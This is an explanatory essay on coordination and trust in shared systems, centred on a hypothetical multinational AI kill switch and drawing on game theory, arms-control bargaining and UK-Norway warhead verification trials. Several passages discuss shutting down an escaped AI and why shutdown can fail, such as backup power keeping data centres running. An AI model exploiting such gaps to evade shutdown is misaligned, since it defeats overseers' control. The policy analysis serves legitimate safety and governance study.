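# Coordination and Trust in Large Shared Technological Systems

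## What makes a shared system with broad authority hard to trust

A shared system is a technical system that several independent parties own, run or depend on together. Examples include the root of the internet's naming system, which networks everywhere rely on to find the computer behind a name, and the American nuclear weapons stationed with allies. Some researchers also want to put the most powerful AI under joint control. In each case, parties that do not fully trust one another have to agree on the system, pay for it, make sure nobody abuses it, and keep relying on it long after the people who made the agreement have left office.

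How hard a shared system is to trust depends mostly on its authority, meaning what the system, or whoever controls it, can do to its members without asking them again. A common standard for the size of shipping containers has almost no authority. A port that dislikes a revision can keep its old cranes and lose some business, but nobody can shut the cranes down remotely. Other systems can disable a member's equipment, exclude the member from a network it needs, or attack it. A member consents to this power once, when it joins, and remains subject to it afterward. It may not discover that it misjudged its partners until its equipment is disabled.

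It also helps to distinguish who owns a system, who operates it and who is subject to it. In a small club these are the same people, but they were different when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Anthropic owned and ran the models, a government department could stop them, and customers abroad had no say in running or stopping them. Rozenshtein objects that no coherent legal framework governs when the US government may use this power.

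A party that depends on a shared system has to worry about what those who control it could do in the future, as well as what they intended in the past. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans read too much into the episode. Reiners sees it as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and thinks Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. That may well be right about the motive, but when the European Union's most senior digital official went to Washington afterwards, with guarantees of future access as the top request, he returned without any.

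### A switch that five states own

Suppose that five states jointly own a switch that can shut down the AI data centres in any of them, as protection against an AI system that its operator can no longer control. One of the five hosts two thirds of the data centres. People have proposed parts of this arrangement. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

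The case for sharing an AI kill switch between countries is that a national one leaves a country exposed to AI built abroad. When the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, the objection in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) was that Britain would remain exposed to AI built in the United States.

It is unclear who would have to agree to the switch. Five governments can sign, but companies own most of the buildings and chips, and a sixth state that stays out can offer its territory to anyone who objects.

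The treaty might let any one of the five members order a shutdown, or it might require a majority or all five to agree. Somebody also has to carry out the order. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers, that whoever has technical control over a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They add that the same kind of switch might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. A member could reasonably accept a switch that disconnects one chip but refuse one that disconnects a data centre.

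Who can block it? On paper, whoever has a veto. In practice the host state has one too, because its police guard the building and its engineers know where the cables run. Nuclear planners have long dealt with this gap between a rule and physical possession. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that even a permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code, only delays a determined holder. (Writers on nuclear command call this power "ability" and keep the word "authority" for permission. Authority in the sense defined above is closer to their "ability".)

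Inspectors would have to check that the switch works, that no member has bypassed it, and that nobody has built a secret data centre. This would bring them close to some of the members' most valuable commercial and military secrets. They would also have to look for hidden commands that let one member act alone. Similar suspicions already exist in the chip trade. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives over possible tracking functions in the company's H20 chips, while American policymakers were considering whether to require controls in hardware.

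Money is another problem. If five states share a switch to stop runaway AI, the state with most of the data centres bears most of the disruption, while the other four and every state that never joined get much of the protection. This strongly encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared system while leaving its costs to others.

Finally, a member state may leave. If its data centres disconnect from the switch the same day, the switch constrains only states that choose to remain members. If they stay connected, joining means permanently giving up some sovereignty, which a state's parliament may never approve. The departing state might also still hold credentials that work on other members' data centres.

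### Wrongful use and wrongful blocking

The switch can fail in two ways. It can act without proper authorisation (wrongful use), because of a forged order, a software fault or a member that goes around the rules. It can also fail to act when the members have properly authorised it (wrongful blocking). A shutdown that all five members approved by the correct procedure, but that turned out to be foolish, is a bad decision rather than a failure of the switch, and better safeguards would not have prevented it.

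Nuclear strategists use the term "always/never dilemma" for the need to have weapons that always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authorisation. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) shows how pursuing either goal can undermine the other. Leaders who fear a surprise attack can give the ability to fire to lower-level commanders in advance, which speeds up the response but leaves fewer people who could stop a mistaken launch. Leaders who fear an unwanted launch can add layers of oversight, but these slow the response and leave the arsenal more exposed to a first strike that kills the leadership.

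The switch involves the same tradeoff, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose each of the five states has a 2% chance per year of issuing an unauthorized shutdown order, perhaps because someone stole its credentials. Suppose also that in a real emergency each has a 10% chance of failing to consent in time, and that the states err independently.

| States whose order the switch requires | Chance of wrongful use in a year | Chance of wrongful blocking in an emergency |
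|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Each step down the table lowers one risk and raises the other. The middle row balances the two fairly well, but less well than it appears to, because the table assumes that governments make errors independently. Five governments that run the same software, or believe the same false alarm, will err together.

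A switch's default matters as much as the number of votes needed to use it. One kind of switch shuts a data centre down only when it receives a stop order, so a data centre with a severed cable keeps running. The licensed chips in the 2024 proposal would stop unless someone authorised them. If those licences needed regular renewal by all five states, a severed cable could shut a data centre down, and so could any one state by refusing to sign. Narang draws a similar line for nuclear forces. A force fails safe if it cannot fire after losing contact with the leadership, and fails deadly if its crews can then fire on their own.

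At present, an AI shutdown may be more likely to be wrongly blocked than wrongly used, although public debate concentrates on wrongful use. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if the United States tried to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. According to the paper, current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how anyone would carry it out. A system shared by five countries would have more places for a shutdown order to stall than one country with a single legal system.

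Building the shutdown into the hardware is the obvious remedy, but it reintroduces the other error. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any control that could remotely disable the company's chips without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position because it wants to sell chips in China. An opinion piece in CyberScoop reaches much the same view without that interest, arguing that the switch proposed in the US Congress could introduce new systemic weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, because attackers would also want control of any channel that carries a lawful order quickly.

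Better communications and spare equipment can reduce both errors, so guarding against one does not always worsen the other. But these measures are expensive, and Narang observes that few nuclear states can afford anything like the American system.

### Enforcement or reassurance

Even a well-built switch depends on its members leaving it connected. Two members, A and B, each choose whether to honour the switch or secretly bypass it. Game theory models this choice in two standard ways, and the remedies differ. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020). Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

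The first picture is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B honours | B bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A bypasses** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If state B honours the switch, state A gets 2 by bypassing it and 1 by honouring it. If B bypasses it, A gets 0 by bypassing it too and −1 by honouring it. A therefore does better by bypassing the switch whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both bypass it and get 0, when each could have had 1 if both had honoured it. Assurances do not help, because a state that fully believed its partner's promise would still gain by bypassing the switch.

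Enforcement does help. A penalty worth more than 1 point makes honouring the switch the better choice in both columns. If inspectors catch only half of all bypasses, the penalty has to exceed 2, so weaker checking requires a harsher penalty. The other solution is to remove the means of cheating. Jervis (1978) applied both games to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, and observed that each player would willingly give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. A state might want a joint switch for the same reason.

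The second picture is the assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare:

| | B honours | B bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A bypasses** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

With only the 1s and 2s swapped, neither state wants to cheat an honest partner. A bypasses the switch only if it expects B to. If A thinks B will honour the switch with probability *t*, then honouring is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) to A and bypassing is worth *t*, so honouring is better when *t* is above one half. If the honest victim of a betrayal loses 9 instead of 1, *t* has to exceed 0.9. This arithmetic underlies Jervis's claim that the fear of exploitation drives the problem more than anything else. It also explains why broad authority is so demanding, since the more a switch can do to a member, the surer that member has to be that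 the others will honour it.

This situation calls for reassurance, which one state can provide by connecting its own data centres first, in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that taking turns solves the stag hunt, because the second player's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. But it doesn't solve a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the second player does better by defecting.

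States usually cannot tell which game the other side is playing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy players can still identify each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The stakes must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would rather take the gain at once, but small enough that a trustworthy one will risk the loss. For the switch, that might mean connecting a few mid-sized data centres before the largest ones. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with players in a laboratory. Intermediate stakes did work best, but players cooperated much less than the model predicted, and low initial trust did lasting harm, contrary to the theory. Governments may behave differently from laboratory players, but there is little reason to expect them to find this easier.

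Whether the switch is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what governments believe about AI. If they think an uncontrollable system would ruin its builder along with everyone else, they have little to gain from a secret bypass and are in a stag hunt. If they think the last state still running its data centres would win a lasting lead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) takes the more pessimistic view of AI development and rates it harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons. Mistaking either game for the other is harmful. Reassuring a cheat invites exploitation, while openly suspecting honest partners can, as Jervis warned, make them more likely to defect.

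Both games are useful for asking whether a member needs a reason not to cheat or only a reason to believe that the others won't. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of the problem, and they do leave out a great deal, including the three other owners of the switch and the fact that one state hosts most of the data centres.

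Arms treaties, nuclear command and key management each offer some guidance for the switch. Arms treaties show that rivals can restrain themselves without a higher authority, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that checking AI agreements poses a similar problem, since the relevant facts are sensitive and the parties may hide them. But each side to an arms treaty normally commands its own weapons, so treaties offer little guidance on running a shared system. Nuclear command has dealt with both errors for decades, though mostly inside a single government that can give orders to its own forces. Key management, including secret sharing (a mathematical way to split a key among several holders), can prevent one holder from acting alone, but it cannot establish whether an emergency is real or force a host government to switch off the backup generators.

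## Why rivals fail to agree even when both would gain

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt describe members who already have a switch and must decide whether to honour it. Rivals often never get that far, even when an agreement would leave all of them better off. The same puzzle arises with war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some way to divide whatever two states are quarrelling over that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders miss such bargains. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. Or they may understand each other perfectly but face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side would later have a reason to break it and, with no higher authority to enforce the deal, cannot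 bind itself to keep it.

### Deals that shift power

Fearon's main example is a state that is growing stronger. To avoid a war while it is still weak, it would promise its declining rival good terms forever. Once it is strong, it can demand more, and nobody can enforce the promise. The rival foresees this, and if decline would hurt it much more than a war would, it does better to fight now. Fearon stresses that the rival fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no attack later. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but it doesn't help here because neither side has misread the other's motives, and a state that can prove it means well today may still be unable to prove how it will bargain once it is much stronger.

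Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side has received as much as it could secure by force. Suppose that a war would destroy a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and that both states care a great deal about the future. The declining state then fights if its rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, this threshold is 25 percentage points. If the rise is smaller, the declining state accepts worse terms instead of fighting.

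An advantage to striking first can also prevent agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Playing the game repeatedly does not help them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. Powell shows that this is again a problem of shifting power, since a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first. A shared system with broad authority could create this danger if the first member to seize control of it could disable the others.

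Rivals sometimes bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there once he had them. The result was a war that, in Fearon's reading, both sides wanted to avoid.

A shared system resembles those islands whenever it favours whoever hosts or builds it. Suppose two states could each get 30 from their own AI laboratory, or 100 together from a joint one, and they agree to split the 100 equally. One would host the joint laboratory and the other would close its own. The host would then have the building, the chips and most of the staff, and could get 80 by running the laboratory alone, so it would have no reason to leave its partner more than 20. The partner foresees this and refuses to join because it can get 30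 by itself, which leaves the two states with a total of 60 instead of 100.

In Powell's terms, hosting would have improved the host's position by 50, while the surplus from cooperating was only 40. If the host could get only 60 by running the laboratory alone, it could credibly promise its partner up to 40, and a deal would be possible. The host could also make the original deal possible by paying its partner more than 10 in advance, if it has that much. Fearon points to an old diplomatic version of this remedy, in which great powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

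Another remedy is to proceed in small steps. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, states bargaining over strategic territory never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. They can fight when a concession shifts power sharply, such as by giving one side control of a mountain pass. This suggests that members will find it easier to agree on a system they can build gradually at several sites than on one that has no value until the host finishes it and then immediately gives the host a decisive advantage.

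Advanced AI might greatly increase a country's power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it developed powerful AI well before its rivals, could convince them that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. They find two obstacles. Penalties that look heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and the country's leaders or their aims may have changed by then.

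Costly signals, which help trustworthy players identify each other in Kydd's model, also work badly here if a state makes the same sacrifice whatever it does later. An aggressive state would send them too, because it has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds its lead. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word, such as the loss of assets held in escrow, is more promising, but it would have to outweigh the enormous gains from cheating.

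Patell and Guest are still fairly hopeful, because real rivals would not be sure that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Given this uncertainty, partial reassurance might be enough to avert a preventive war. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, argues that the risk of war before any state builds superintelligence is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. Persuading a rival not to attack is easier than persuading it to hand over authority, so Patell and Guest's optimism applies only partly to shared systems.

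The commitment problem alone may not explain every failure. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts it would have caused the war without other problems, such as uncertainty about who would fight.

### Why inspections do not settle the matter

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons because of the transparency–security trade-off, the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and showing so much that the other side gains an advantage. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to inspectors, and the trade-off is what makes doing so unattractive.

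In their model, a monitoring state and an arming state bargain in each period over a set of disputed issues. The arming state can also pay for an attempt to develop a new military capability, and can try again if it fails. If it succeeds, everybody learns of it at once, and the arming state can demand better terms. The monitoring state can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, which Coe and Vaynman treat alike as costly ways of protecting its position.

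Without a deal, the arming state arms. It also keeps inspectors out, because opening itself up would make it do worse in a fight. It is not trying to hide its arming, which everyone expects anyway.

A deal gives the arming state better terms on the disputed issues in return for not arming. In a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In an open deal, the arming state also cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors or reporting data. Coe and Vaynman prove that a closed deal is possible if and only if

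δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where the symbols mean the following:

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning how much more the two states get in total with a deal than without one.
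- k is the cost of one period of arming.
- W is what the arming state can expect to get, from then on, once it has the new capability.
- V is what it can expect if the monitoring state catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what the arming state stands to lose. It loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, since success is public, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it. The reward cannot exceed S, because the monitoring state would then be better off with no deal.

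As a hypothetical example, suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream of present and future periods worth 10. Without a deal, the two states end up in a conflict that leaves the monitoring state with 5 and the arming state with 3, so S is 2. With the new capability, the arming state would get 9, so W − V is 6. Each attempt to acquire it lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 − 0.1, or 0.98, and the condition holds when the detection rate τ is at least about 0.43. Raising the chance of success to 30% raises the temptation to 1.52 and the required detection rate to about 0.78.

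| Chance that one period of arming succeeds (λ) | Detection rate the deal needs (τ) | Is a deal possible if the arming state can safely allow only 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | No |
| 0.4 | Above 1 | No, and perfect detection would not help |

The middle column is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can meet it, the states can make a closed deal. If not, they need an open deal, which must meet much the same condition, but with the higher detection rate that inspections bring.

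An open deal must also meet a security requirement, which the last column represents with a simple cap of 0.6. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, the monitoring state will do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has seen, than by keeping the deal. The arming state knows that the monitoring state cannot commit in advance to keeping the deal, so inspections meant to solve one commitment problem create a second.

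In reality the cap depends on how fast the arming state could arm. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula for the security requirement, with the same numbers, inspections can raise the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict from 5 to about 5.9 when λ is 0.2, but only to about 5.3 when λ is 0.3. A state that could arm quickly is more tempted to expel the inspectors and do so, which leaves less room for the other side to gain from what it has learned. Faster arming therefore increases the amount of inspection required for a deal while reducing the amount that is acceptable.

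Coe and Vaynman prove that if there were no trade-off and inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But the proof assumes that periods are short, so that λ is small and the monitoring state can react before much arming has happened. In the example, once λ exceeds about 0.35, even certain detection does not make a deal possible. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less so for software. A thief can copy a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, far faster than governments can agree on a response, and a hidden command in a shutdown switch could work at once. For such systems the result holds only if the members have arranged to react very quickly.

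In most shared systems, every member both inspects and is inspected. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both monitor, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state. If the same holds for the five states that own a switch, whether they can all agree depends on the member with the most to hide.

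The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what is being limited. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without entering military bases. Turning the finished material into weapons is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military sites, so a ban on it would require much more intrusive inspections. The trade-off also depends on the state, since a country with a free press and privately owned facilities has fewer secrets to lose than one where the military runs the factories and helps keep the government in power.

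Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related idea on 24 modern military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is specialised enough for states to tolerate intensive inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and most space weapons look like civilian equipment and depend on widely used technology. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone, because states have reached almost no agreements there. AI data centres probably lie close to it. The buildings are easy to find, but the same chips can serve a bank or an army, and inspectors who look closely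 enough to tell which may also see commercial and military secrets.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their theory in three very different settings. In the first, the United States and Iraq failed between 1990 and 2003 to make a deal that would have spared both a war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

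Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

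Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but the case cannot establish this. Inspections were dangerous to Saddam because the United States wanted to remove him, and a government with that aim might have gone to war over something else. The tapes do show that a state with no forbidden weapons can have a strong reason to behave as if it had them.

The great powers had more success limiting warships between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted large warships until the mid-1930s without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon learn of any new battleship. Talks to limit armies and air forces failed. Conscription could expand an army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

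Governments knew that inspections could work on land and in the air, because the Allies had used them to supervise Germany after the First World War. Britain did not want inspections at home. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose "the bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few war supplies the country had. If France saw this, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

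In conference transcripts and internal British and American records, Coe and Vaynman found little sign that governments decided what the treaties covered by limiting offensive weapons and keeping defensive ones. The records do contain arguments about which weapons were offensive.

In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections at their own plants. By 1972, when the two countries signed SALT I, each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves. The agreement therefore limited launchers rather than missiles and needed no inspectors.

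This comparison fits the theory well, but more than the satellites had changed. As the appendix acknowledges, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse it.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspections because the missiles were on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets suspected espionage. The Americans then began to imagine Soviet inspectors in their own stealth and radar plants, and critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a cereal factory to inspection. In the second round, from 1985, the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, with a sensor at the gate of one Soviet plant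 that recognised banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger. They decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians overruled him.

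Coe and Vaynman describe this as a reassessment of the trade-off, and the negotiators' memoirs support them. The chief American negotiator wrote about verification in almost exactly these terms. But Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership made the reassessment, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want a deal and to rein in the military. The case shows that an agreement had to overcome the trade-off, but not how much was due to better inspections and how much to a new government that was readier to accept them.

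The Soviet Union did not object to inspections on principle. It accepted them in 1959 in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. In the early 1960s the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not agree on the inspections that an underground ban would have required.

Together, these cases are good evidence that governments on both sides recognised the trade-off, worried about it and shaped agreements around it, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings and judged for themselves how severe the participants thought the trade-off was, without a numerical measure of severity or temptation. In several cases, something else changed at the same time.

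Coe and Vaynman write that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries, a figure they computed from a dataset of inflation-adjusted national military spending. This measures how large the arms races were, and does not mean that the trade-off caused 40% of the world's military spending or that better inspections would have saved that much. The superpowers would have spent heavily on many things that nobody proposed to limit, and some of the money went to weapons while agreements were in force. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of failures.

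### Other reasons for failure

Many historians blame domestic politics, especially hawks who would not accept a treaty with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections had carried no security risk, the negotiators could have given the hawks all the inspections they wanted. This argument works well for hawks who sincerely worry about cheating, but not for those who would oppose any deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an agreement today without a significant faction in Congress objecting that the concessions were not worth it.

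Other historians emphasise that American leaders believed in nuclear superiority and most liked limits on weapons in which the Soviets were ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer an agreement that preserves its lead to a costlier race that does the same. This holds in their model because both sides know how strong they are and can compensate each other on other issues. Real governments find it much harder to sign a treaty that records their inferiority, and a leader who expects to win a race may not think the other side's offer reflects that advantage.

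Weisiger raises a more basic objection. Rivals have to want a deal before they can argue about inspections, and he thinks today's great powers do not want one badly enough, because their leaders see little harm in failing to agree and each hopes to trade arms control for concessions elsewhere, such as over Ukraine. In the model, this means that leaders think S is small. In the example above, with λ at 0.2, a fall in S from 2 to 1 would make a deal impossible even with perfect detection. If Weisiger is right, better inspection technology will achieve little until something frightens governments as much as the Cuban missile crisis did.

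The bleakest view is that adversaries want incompatible things. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China are building up their forces to overturn an international order that the United States wants to preserve, so they have no interest in the stability that arms control is supposed to bring. Trachtenberg quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. Britain and France, for example, are easy partners for the United States, but it has no need to limit their weapons.

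Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes that whatever one state gains on the disputed issues, the other loses. A deal is still possible because arming costs money that both could save, and good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Declared enemies signed SALT I and the INF Treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such agreements must fail. Trachtenberg would reply that the Soviets greatly expanded their large offensive missile forces after the treaties of 1972 and that Russia later violated the INF Treaty. Both positions are partly right, because enemies can limit one kind of weapon for a while and go on competing in others, as the great powers did when they stopped building battleships and kept building aircraft. Enemies who share a system need more than a temporary limit on one kind of weapon, because they have to keep running the system together.

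## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman's proof implies that rivals could make far more deals if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Engineers have been trying to design such inspections for nuclear warheads since at least the 1990s, and some researchers now hope to do the same for AI data centres.

Suppose a state has promised to dismantle a warhead and invites foreign inspectors to watch. The inspectors want to know whether a sealed container holds weapons material. They could measure its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal the exact composition of the plutonium, which the host may regard as secret. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, showing them too much would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

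An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes an agreed test. Norway and the United Kingdom describe one in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a report on the first research of this kind between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compares them with those of the material the host has declared. The device shows a green light if the material is present or a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, and then deletes the data.

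In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments describe a later version that checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade. It calculates the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, but shows inspectors only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold.

### Why both sides must trust the device

If the host supplies the measuring device and inspectors see only a green light, they cannot tell whether the device measured anything or the host wired the light to stay green. If the inspectors bring their own device, the host cannot be sure that it doesn't secretly store or transmit the measurement. The inspectors cannot open the device afterwards to check it, because by then it has handled secret data.

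Britain and Norway responded by designing the device together, and each then built a prototype. Joint design lets both sides know what every part is for, but it does not prove that a particular device follows the design.

Random selection can deal with that gap. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices but has rigged one. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. The host has a one in ten chance of avoiding detection, because the inspectors must pick the rigged device for the measurement. If the host rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them home. The device that measured the warhead never has to leave the host's custody. The British and Norwegian device allowed a similar check on its parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine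 the one removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

These checks are easier if the hardware is simple and its design is open to both sides. The two countries used standard commercial components so that inspectors could spot an unauthorised change. They also wrote two versions of the software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, a high-level language, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs. Ada is easier to read, but an inspector who relies on it must also trust the compiler that translates it.

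A more ambitious remedy is zero-knowledge measurement, which keeps the secret out of the raw data. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts, so that a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000. The inspectors see the same total on both detectors and learn nothing about the warhead's shape, while a fake would produce uneven totals.

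The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the method requires the host to prepare two sets of detectors. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on the disputed warhead, and use the other on a warhead they already accept as genuine. A host that had prepared one set for a fake would fail a round half the time, and would be very unlikely to pass ten in a row. But the method still needs one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine.

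### The trials with Norway

In June 2009 the two countries tested their device in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, partly to avoid leaking real weapons knowledge, so Norway played the nuclear-armed "Torland" and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs and let Luvania follow one of them through the process. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

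The hosts took away phones and watches, escorted the inspectors and checked their notes before letting them leave. The inspectors sealed rooms and containers and added a dab of glitter glue to each seal. They photographed the glitter's random pattern, which would have made a substitute seal easy to spot.

The information barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it. They reported high confidence that the object had followed the declared path, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked. But some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so a few of them had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. Because the inspectors used equipment supplied by the host without authenticating it, the exercise tested the procedures around the barrier better than it tested whether inspectors should trust the barrier's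 results.

The measurements also could not show that the object had been a bomb in the first place. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. Inspectors can follow a container continuously for days, but they still rely partly on the host's word for what it held at the start. Documents about the weapon's history helped only a little.

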